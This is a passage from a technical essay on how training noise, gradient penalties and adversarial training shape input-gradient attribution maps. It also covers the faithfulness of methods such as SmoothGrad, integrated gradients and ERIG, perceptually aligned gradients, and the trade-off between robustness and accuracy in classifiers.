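The middle term is an L2 gradient penalty of strength σ². The last term depends on curvature and can be negative, which would make it a poor penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it has little effect at the minimum. A flexible network with plenty of data minimises the squared error by outputting the average label for each input, apart from a correction of order σ². The errors f − y then average to nearly zero at each input, even if individual errors are large, so the last term is only of order σ⁴.

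In a linear model, H is zero and the formula is exact. The gradient is the weight vector, so noise amounts to weight decay. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) found a similar result for networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. With enough noisy copies of the training data, noise acts as a weighted penalty on the squared weights. In a deep network whose layers are all trained, the gradient is not the weight vector, and noise and weight decay can affect the map quite differently.

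Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) compared noise with an explicit penalty on handwritten digits in *Adding noise to the input of a model*. The test error was 1.82% with neither, 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty. Penalising the gradient at noisy copies of the images lowered the error to 1.19%. The derivation predicts the similar gains from noise and the penalty, but similar error rates don't show that the networks have similar gradients.

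For a classifier with two classes, a logit z and a probability p, the same expansion of the usual loss gives a penalty of ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇z‖₂², again without a curvature term. Bishop's formula for this loss is equivalent, and *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) extends it to many classes and to noise in every layer. When p is 0.99 for the correct class, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Noise therefore keeps penalising the logit's gradient long after a loss-gradient penalty has become very small.

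### When the approximation fails

The expansion uses only the slope and curvature at x, so it fails when the noise reaches places where the function behaves differently. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, with an output of 1. If the label is also 1, the formula predicts that noise adds nothing to the loss. But with σ = 1, the 16% or so of noisy copies that land below 1 raise the average squared error to about 0.075. This increase comes from the slope below x = 1, which a penalty computed only at x = 2 misses. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) shows more generally that the quality of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally.

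The curvature term can also cause problems. Bishop's argument for dropping it holds at the minimum and in the limit of large datasets, but training starts far from the minimum and usually has one label per input. Rifai and colleagues warn that if the predictions are too high or too low on average, the term can reward very strong curvature.

Camuto and colleagues measured the part their formula leaves out. In six-layer networks, it was smaller than the penalty at the start of training and throughout the first 100 steps. This is weak evidence about the end of training, but they also trained networks on house numbers with the penalty instead of noise, and the test loss changed in almost the same way as it did with noise. Those networks had smooth activation functions, so the result may not hold for ReLU.

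For ReLU networks, noise has a theoretical advantage over an explicit gradient penalty. A strong penalty works poorly in these networks because shifting a unit's bend usually leaves the gradient at x unchanged. With noise, shifting the bend changes how many noisy copies of x fall on each side of it, so the average loss changes smoothly. However, Rifai and colleagues found that ReLU networks gained less from noise than from the penalty. Their penalty was mild and their datasets were small, so this doesn't settle which is better at scale.

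### Noise in training or noise in the map

SmoothGrad also uses Gaussian noise, but only after training. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, which gives exactly the gradient of a blurred function, where each output is an average of the network's outputs nearby. The network itself doesn't change. If the derivative for one pixel swings between +1 and −1 over tiny distances, SmoothGrad gives roughly zero, although the network's output still reacts to tiny changes in that pixel. Training with noise penalises both the positive and the negative slopes, so it discourages these swings in the network itself, and a plain gradient then describes the network that makes the predictions.

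*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) gives theoretical support for the benefit and the drawback of smoothing maps after training. Smoothing improves the paper's bound on how much a map varies between training runs by a factor of 1/σ, but it also makes the map differ from the original. Smilkov and colleagues judged the effect of training noise on maps only by eye, so their observation that it sharpens maps doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

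### Proteins with a planted signal

Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, tested faithfulness directly. They wanted an alternative to adversarial training, which makes gradients more faithful but can cost accuracy. They built three artificial tasks from sequences of 40 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Each sequence has three parts:

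- The signal determines the class. In the "helix" task, a sequence belongs to the high class if it contains at least six consecutive amino acids from the set V, I, Y, F, W and L.
- The distractor is a stretch of six that mixes amino acids from this set with others. It occurs in every sequence, so it carries no information about the class.
- The remaining positions hold random amino acids from outside the set.

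The "turn" and "sheet" tasks use other sets. Adebayo and colleagues required each network to classify close to 100% of the test sequences correctly, and to do as well with the distractor blanked out. They also state that changing the distractor did not alter the logits. Unchanged logits are a stronger requirement than unchanged accuracy, which would still allow a small dependence on the distractor, like the one that occlusion revealed in BlockMNIST.

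They measure Precision@k, the share of the k highest-scoring positions that belong to the signal, where k is the number of positions the signal occupies. For a six-position signal, a map with five signal positions in its top six scores 0.83, and a random ranking averages 6/40, or 0.15. They trained five networks per setting and used 50 test sequences. The table shows results for the convolutional network on the helix, turn and sheet tasks, in that order, with noise and adversarial training at their low settings.

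| Training | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.83 |
| Dropout | 0.39, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.86, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Weight decay | 0.45, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |

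Training with random noise nearly doubled the precision of the input gradient, and adversarial training made it almost perfect. Weight decay improved precision slightly, while dropout reduced it. Adebayo and colleagues found no systematic difference between the convolutional network and a fully connected one.

The low scores of the unregularised gradient may have the same cause as feature leakage. In a distractor such as VINFWL, replacing the N with a Y would complete a run of six and change the class, so a network that has learned the rule should be sensitive to that letter. The gradient would then correctly reflect the effect of substituting the letter but not of blanking it, and Adebayo and colleagues define faithfulness by blanking.

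### Errors in the figures

The paper gives conflicting figures for the unregularised gradient. In its text, average precision is 0.12 for the input gradient and 0.09 for SmoothGrad, but in its table the values are 0.41 to 0.47. The lower figures would be worse than chance, and the higher ones nearly three times chance level. Training with noise improves average precision either way, by about 0.7 on the text's figures or about 0.4 on the table's, but anyone quoting the size of the improvement should mention the conflict.

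Other entries look like copying errors. The rows for low and medium noise match in 11 of 12 figures, so the table can't show how much noise is best. The rows for low and medium adversarial strength match in all 12. On the helix task, SmoothGrad reaches 0.86 with dropout and 0.85 with weight decay, although the text reports no meaningful improvement from either. These two scores might be errors or real effects confined to one task. The plain gradient's improvement from training with noise is more credible because it appears on all three tasks.

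### Did noise preserve accuracy?

Adebayo and colleagues present noise as a way to get faithful gradients without the loss of accuracy caused by adversarial training. Their artificial tasks cannot test this, because for each method they tried three strengths and chose the strongest that still classified the test set perfectly. Every method therefore had 100% accuracy, including adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.09. The loss of accuracy they cite, from 80.4% to 71%, comes from earlier work on ImageNet, not proteins.

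The paper also includes a real task, predicting whether variants of an antibody bind to a target protein, with data on about 36,000 mutated sequences. Adebayo and colleagues aligned the sequences by inserting gap symbols so that corresponding parts of the antibodies occupied the same positions, and they treated the gaps as distractors. In the printed maps, the unregularised network's gradient gives the gaps substantial scores, but the gradients of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks do not.

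The result is plausible. If every sequence has a gap at the same position, the training data don't constrain how the network responds to a change there, so the gradient is as arbitrary as it is along the unconstrained direction in a DNA model. Noise changes the numbers that encode the gap while keeping the label, which should lead training to flatten the response. But the evidence is a figure, with no precision score or accuracy for any of the networks. Adebayo and colleagues also conjecture that gaps help a network find the relevant regions, in which case some of the score given to gaps may be justified.

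### A better formula instead of a new network

The most serious objection to retraining is that, on these tasks, someone who already uses integrated gradients would have to replace the network for almost no gain. In the same table, integrated gradients scored 0.83 to 0.86 on the unregularised network, slightly above the plain gradient of the noise-trained one. Adding noise to the training changed the precision of integrated gradients by only −0.01 to +0.04.

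Bhusal and colleagues' ROAD scores also favoured integrated gradients for images, but the method does not always perform so well. Shah and colleagues found that it highlighted the irrelevant block in BlockMNIST. The encoding of proteins may explain the difference. Absent amino acids have an input of zero, so with an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns no attribution to substitutions that would complete a run, whereas it can still highlight the visible pattern in BlockMNIST.

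Defenders of retraining can reply that integrated gradients costs more per map, depends on a baseline and can be unstable. Recent work on a modified formula, entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG), allows a test of all three points. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also move from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step they divide the change in the output among the features, using the weights

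wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

and a feature's score is the sum of its shares. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. For two features with gradients of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 3, and 0.51 and 0.49 at τ = 100. An older method called IDGI uses weights proportional to the squared gradient, here 0.8 and 0.2.

These results are for an ordinary ResNet-101 on ImageNet, with τ = 3. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small perturbations of the image. Relative input stability is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image. Lower is better for both metrics and for deletion.

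| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.00009 | 1.1 |

ERIG scored better than integrated gradients on both insertion and deletion for all six networks tested on ImageNet, without retraining. It scored about the same as IDGI, so the gain in faithfulness seems to come from squaring the gradients, which both methods do.

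### Cost, baseline and stability

Computing time is a drawback only for people who need many maps. On the graphics processor that Myana and colleagues used, integrated gradients took about 1.6 milliseconds per step and ERIG about 2.0. At 200 steps, a map takes roughly 0.3 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.4 with ERIG, a delay that a doctor looking at one scan would not notice. For a million images, integrated gradients would need about 88 hours, compared with under half an hour for plain gradients.

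The baseline still matters for ERIG, and its effect is hard to predict. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines on two networks. Replacing black with another constant colour barely changed faithfulness or localisation. A Gaussian noise baseline cut the overlap between the map and the object by three quarters in EVA-02, a transformer, but barely changed it in ResNet-101. Using a random colour for each image made ResNet-101's maps over 100 times more sensitive to perturbations but did not affect EVA-02's. A plain gradient needs no baseline, so this part of the reply is correct.

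The argument from stability is weaker, because a change of formula can evidently improve stability too, though the size of that improvement is less clear than it appears in the table. Maximum sensitivity does not adjust for the overall size of the scores, which accounts for much of the apparent 8,000-fold gain over integrated gradients. Relative input stability does adjust for it, and by that measure the gain was between 4-fold and 84-fold across the six networks. Even this measure can overstate ERIG's stability, because ERIG gives every pixel some share of each step, and the resulting even background makes the map larger without making its visible pattern any steadier. At a very high temperature, all pixels would get the same score, and the map would be very stable but useless. On a dataset of pet photographs, ERIG had the worst relative input stability of six methods in one of the five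 networks.

Retraining doesn't guarantee stability either. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training can reduce stability by one measure, and Adebayo and colleagues did not measure stability after training with noise. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) trains directly for stable integrated gradients, but its penalty was still large when training stopped, a sign that the optimisation had not worked well.

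A better formula still leaves room for improvement. Myana and colleagues also tested ERIG on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images whose parts can be removed one at a time. The correctness score compares how a map ranks the parts with how much the output drops when each part is removed. ERIG's scores convert to average rank correlations of about 0.22, 0.40 and 0.53 in three networks, compared with 0.18, 0.34 and 0.30 for integrated gradients. On the proteins, the plain gradient of an adversarially trained network reached 0.99, which no formula matched on the unregularised network. Nobody has run ERIG and noise training on the same task, so they can only be compared across different data. Of the two, only a new formula can explain the past decisions of a network already in use. Noise training is easy enough to try on a new network alongside integrated gradients, provided that someone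 checks the network's accuracy.

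## Why robust models have cleaner gradients, and when accuracy suffers

Gradient penalties, adversarial training and training noise all make networks more robust, and tend to make their input gradients easier to read. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people find relevant, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Later researchers called these readable gradients perceptually aligned. The paper also argued that making a network robust may unavoidably reduce its accuracy. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed an explanation of the alignment that also predicts when accuracy should fall.

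### Directions on and off the manifold

Photographs occupy a thin slice, called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph, such as slightly softer lighting, produce another plausible photograph and so stay on the manifold, while others, such as added static, move off it. In the simple DNA model, one of the four dimensions at each position was off the manifold.

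Let g be the input gradient of one output f, and let g_off be the part of it perpendicular to the manifold. Let u be random Gaussian noise and u_off its perpendicular part. Srinivas and colleagues measure off-manifold robustness by the ratio

ρ₁ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²,

and on-manifold gradient alignment by

ρ₂ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

A low ρ₁ means that little of the network's response to noise comes from off-manifold changes. A low ρ₂ means that the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold.

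Their first theorem is that the two ratios become equal as the noise approaches zero. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u, and the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Only g_off contributes to the response to u_off, so the average squared response to u_off is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by σ²‖g‖² cancels σ² and leaves ρ₂. If the data lie along the horizontal axis and the gradient is (3, 1), both ratios are 1/10.

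An ordinary network responds to off-manifold changes in its input, so the part of its attribution map that reflects them is accurate. A robust network responds to them less, which makes its map cleaner but not necessarily more faithful.

For images, most of the gradient can lie off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold of CIFAR-10 photographs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here 128) and rebuilds it. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a randomly oriented gradient would on average have 96% of its squared length off the manifold. The figure for one DNA position is 25%, so there is much less off-manifold gradient to remove.

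### Signal and distractor

A gradient on the manifold could still highlight the wrong pixels, because swapping one plausible background for another is also an on-manifold change. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the rest, the distractor, statistically independent of the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the animal is the signal.

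Their second theorem concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives every class its true probability for each image and so has the highest accuracy possible. Its behaviour is undefined where no images occur, so they assume slightly noisy data that can fall anywhere. For equally common classes, its gradient is

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. At a background pixel, both classes have the same slope, say 2, so subtracting the probability-weighted average slope from the cat slope gives 2 − (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2) = 0. At a pixel on the ear, the slopes might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the same subtraction gives 1 − (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.6. The distractor in the background cancels, leaving only the signal on the ear. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that people find gradients perceptually aligned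 exactly when the gradients lie on the signal.

The proof assumes that the slope at a distractor pixel is the same for every class. This fails when the signal's position can vary. In the earlier example of feature leakage, one of five positions held a 1 or a −1, which gave the label, and the other four held zeros. With a little noise added, the empty positions in the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) count as distractors, but the probability of the label −1 includes the possibility that noise has hidden a −1 at any one of them. The exact gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier at this input is proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25, 0.25). This is much better than the equal scores of the max-margin classifier, but some leakage remains even in an ideal classifier when the evidence varies in position.

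### Why training suppresses off-manifold directions first

A squared gradient penalty weights all directions equally, but as λ grows it should still shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient, g_off, before the on-manifold part, g_on. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the penalty equals λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². Shrinking g_on raises the ordinary loss, because the network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to distinguish the training images. Shrinking g_off does not raise this loss, because no training image lies in those directions. Accuracy should therefore hold up until the penalty is strong enough to reduce g_on as well.

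Srinivas and colleagues argue this informally and say they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect. They support the argument with linear models, where weight decay makes the weights a combination of the training inputs, with no off-manifold part. They also say that a feature uncorrelated with the label gets a weight of zero, but this is not true in general. If x₁ is the label plus noise and x₂ is the same noise, x₂ is uncorrelated with the label, yet x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly.

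The Pythagorean split also applies only to L2 penalties, whereas the most common form of adversarial training amounts to an L1 penalty. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the output must rise by 2 when both rise by 1. The gradients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both achieve this. The L2 penalty is 2 for the first and 4 for the second, so (1, 1), which lies on the manifold, minimises it. The L1 penalty is 2 for both. The gradient (2, 0) is sparser, but half of its squared length is off the manifold. Sparse maps and on-manifold maps are therefore different goals, and this explanation accounts better for on-manifold maps. Srinivas and colleagues used an L2 limit in their own adversarial training.

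### Three regimes of robustness

To test the prediction, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise and adversarial examples, at many strengths and with ten random starts. They then moved test images a fixed distance along the estimated manifold or away from it, and measured how much the output changed.

Alignment was harder to measure because nobody has the Bayes optimal classifier for photographs. Instead, they compared each gradient with the score, ∇log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The estimate is (D(x) − x)/σ², where D(x) is the model's denoised version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise. They measured how similar the gradient and score look using LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images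 produce in another network and tends to agree with human judgements.

| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Large, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than the on-manifold response | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
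| Excessive robustness | Small | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

All the training methods produced this sequence as their strength increased, which is good evidence for the predicted order. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels also lost both accuracy and alignment when training was too strong. The paper shows accuracy only as curves, so it is unclear exactly how much accuracy is lost in the middle regime. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, had already found that adversarial training with a low perturbation limit gives aligned gradients and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training, but not much robustness.

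The name "Bayes-aligned" is stronger than the measurements support. The middle regime begins roughly where the network responds less to an off-manifold change than to an on-manifold change of the same length. But with 128 dimensions on the manifold and 2,944 off it, 96% of the gradient's squared length is still off the manifold when the two responses are equal. The typical off-manifold response would have to be about a fifth of the on-manifold one for half of the squared length to lie on the manifold.

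### Perceptual alignment is not faithfulness

The score is also only a proxy for the ideal gradient, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. It points in the direction that makes the whole picture more probable, including the background, so it lies on the data manifold but not necessarily on the signal. The gradient of a classifier that correctly ignored the background could therefore be less similar to the score than a gradient that traced everything in the picture.

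Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 has a further problem. They summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the total with the score, but the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the total gradient without changing any prediction. The map in this comparison could therefore show the object in detail but have no bearing on the classification. They got the same pattern when they compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone with a diffusion model for that class, but a single logit also includes any function shared by all the logits.

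Other evidence that robust networks resemble human vision is also limited. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that such claims rested mostly on visualisations. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) measured how well a map matches its image and found that the link with robustness holds on average but is much weaker for individual images, especially on ImageNet. This weakness matters because people usually use a map to understand one image. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, many of them measuring similarity to biological vision, and found only a weak average correlation with robustness, although a few benchmarks predicted it well.

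Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal hypothesis more directly by placing a letter A above or below each handwritten digit, as a known distractor, and adding noise to either the digit or the letter. The ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' results on BlockMNIST, a similarly simple task.

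Some datasets have no distractor. In plain MNIST, the whole digit is evidence and the rest of the image is blank. Chalasani and colleagues still found that adversarial training made maps sparser on MNIST, and the L1 penalty can explain this result even though there was no distractor to remove. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often gives information about the class. For example, if some classes are animals and others are galaxies, a patch of grass rules out the galaxies. The Bayes optimal gradient may then cover most of the image, and Srinivas and colleagues accept that nobody should expect such a map to be interpretable.

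### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Srinivas and colleagues' account suggests that moderate robustness barely reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task where the loss is larger. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

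With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations short of the mean. That gives an accuracy of 99.87%, far better than the strong feature. Combining all the features with the best weights gives 99.95%.

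An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean in the opposite class. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
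| All features, best weights | 99.95% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0.9999 |

The robust classifier has a far sparser map but makes about a hundred times as many errors. Both maps are faithful, because the robust classifier uses one feature and the other uses 10,001. Unless attacks are a real concern, anyone who chose the robust classifier for its clearer map would be choosing the worse classifier.

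No classifier can avoid this conflict when ε is at least 2η. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ then has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% thus limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The limit arises because an attacked example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an untouched example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it is wrong on one of them. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong (95% against 5%), so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate.

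### What forces the trade-off in this task

The result depends on the strong feature, x₁, sometimes disagreeing with the label, because otherwise the robust classifier would be perfect. The weak features must also hold information that x₁ lacks, or dropping them would not reduce accuracy.

How much accuracy a robust classifier loses also depends on the size of the attack. At ε = 0.03, the attack already cancels the average of the weak features, which is consistent with the threshold that Chalasani and colleagues derived for one-layer models. At ε = 0.01, classifying by the average alone is still correct 97.7% of the time, so a robust classifier can keep the weak features and most of the accuracy.

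Finally, the attacker must be able to change every feature at once. Suppose instead that the L2 length of the whole perturbation is limited to 1.1. The attacker can reverse the strong feature, but a perturbation of that length spread evenly over the 10,000 weak features shifts each by only 0.011, and their average stays right 97% of the time. Under this attack, the weak features are the robust ones, so the robust classifier's map would be diffuse. A sparse map therefore results from the L∞ limit, not from robustness in general.

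Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analyses a different family of tasks, in which every feature is normally distributed and the attacker has an L2 limit. When the features vary independently, the most robust classifier gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where μᵢ is the feature's mean for the positive class (and −μᵢ its mean for the negative class), λᵢ is its variance, and τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's strength. If all variances are equal, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor. The robust classifier then makes the same predictions as the ordinary one and loses no accuracy.

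When the variances are unequal, the proportions change. For example, with means of 2 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 0.04, the ordinary weights are 2 and 12.5. The second feature gets the larger weight because it varies so little that it is reliable despite its small mean. At τ = 1, which corresponds to an attack of length 1.11, the weights become 1 and 0.48. Clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.7%, while accuracy under attack rises from 12% to 84%. The first feature also replaces the second as the largest in the map.

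Kumano proves that this trade-off persists with unlimited training data. He also trained six-layer transformers on pairs of classes from real photographs. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

### Are real images separated?

Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble these tasks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case against an inherent trade-off. If any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest example is right on every example, and stays right when an attacker moves the input by less than r. Yang and colleagues searched each of four datasets for the closest pair of training images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest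 difference in any one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (grouped classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack size, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the task used by Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its normal distributions overlap.

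However, a sample from that task would easily pass the same check. Two random examples typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while the attack size is only 0.06. No dataset of realistic size would contain a close pair, yet the trade-off provably exists. Examples in high dimensions are almost always far apart, so their distances are little evidence of whether the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues concede that their measurements cannot establish separation for the underlying distribution.

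There is also direct evidence of overlap in CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust network with changes of at most 0.031 and showed the attacked images to people. They estimate that about 10% of these images no longer fit their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests that an attack can move an image into another class with a change one seventh the size of the distance between the closest training images. A network that kept the original label on such an image would be excessively robust in the sense of Srinivas and colleagues.

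### Data, model size and the strength of the attack

Even if some trade-off is inherent, present methods may lose more accuracy than they need to. In Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93.5% of them under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network evidently could be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but was much less so on new ones. On SVHN, adding dropout reduced the clean accuracy gap between ordinary training and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 4.0 to 2.6 points, and raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 54% to 62%.

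More data does not necessarily close the accuracy gap. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. With more examples, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced clean accuracy. A plausible reason is that weak features are hard to learn from a few examples, so a network loses little accuracy by ignoring them, whereas ordinary training can use them when data is plentiful.

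Newer training methods have recovered part of the loss. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5%, with slightly higher robust accuracy. But robust models are still generally less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 published robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models lost between 3.5 and 17.5 points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

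Robustness and accuracy can also conflict because the model is too simple, even when the data allow both. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two classes and a classifier that can take any shape. They prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes optimal boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. The result requires one class to become clearly more likely than the other as soon as an input moves away from the Bayes optimal boundary.

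In the smooth case, the loss of accuracy should shrink even faster than this distance. Close to the Bayes optimal boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so misclassifying inputs there reduces accuracy only slightly. The width of the misclassified strip and the imbalance between the classes inside it are both proportional to ε, so the lost accuracy is roughly proportional to ε². Halving a small perturbation limit should therefore cut the lost accuracy to about a quarter, while the equivalent gradient penalty only halves. This may be why Chalasani and colleagues, among others, obtained noticeably sparser maps with tiny perturbations and almost no loss of accuracy.

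The theorem is less reassuring about photographs than it sounds. Its constants depend on the data. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of 0.06 is enough to ruin a classifier. With finite data, the result of Morris and colleagues requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, and photographs have thousands of features.

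Another way to limit the loss of accuracy is to require less robustness for some inputs than for others. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines a classifier whose protected region around each input is large where other classes are far away and small where they are close. By construction, it is as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues similarly advise against making a network more robust than the Bayes optimal classifier. This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows how robust that classifier is for real images. A developer can instead increase the strength of robustness training in small steps and stop when accuracy on held-out images starts to fall.

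## Smoothness from activation functions, learning rate and other routine choices

Routine training choices, such as the activation function, the learning rate and the loss, affect attribution maps, as do additions to training such as gradient penalties, adversarial examples and noise. Most of these routine choices are easy to change. Several mainly affect the maps' stability, because they alter the network's curvature, which is how fast its input gradient changes as the input changes.

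### Curvature in a one-layer model

Bhusal and colleagues derive the link for a model with a single unit, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function:

1. The input gradient is H′(w·x)w, the slope of the activation times the weights.
2. When the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by a vector of length |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| × ‖w‖.
3. The slope can change by at most the largest second derivative of H times the distance moved, which is |w·(x′ − x)|.
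4. That distance is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖.

Putting these together gives

‖change in gradient‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

Weight decay should therefore help by shrinking ‖w‖, and a smoother activation should help by lowering max|H″|. Softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and its second derivative is at most β/4. For w = (3, 4), β = 10 and an input change of length 0.01, the bound is 2.5 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.625. Reducing β to 1 divides this bound by ten, and halving the weights divides it by four. As β grows, Softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at its corner.

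Part of the benefit of weight decay is just that it dims the map. Halving the weights also halves the slope's contribution to the map, so the bound falls by three quarters in absolute terms but only by half relative to the size of the gradient. A viewer would most notice changes in the map's pattern, which a single unit can't produce. Its gradient always points along w, so with Softplus the map only gets brighter or dimmer. The pattern changes only when several units contribute in varying proportions.

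### Smoother activations in deep networks

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) extended the bound to fully connected networks of any depth in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. The bound again grows with the second derivative of the activation, and even faster with the weights. Halving every weight in a three-layer network lowers it at least 16-fold. They also derived a version for ReLU that depends only on the weights, so weight decay should help ReLU networks too.

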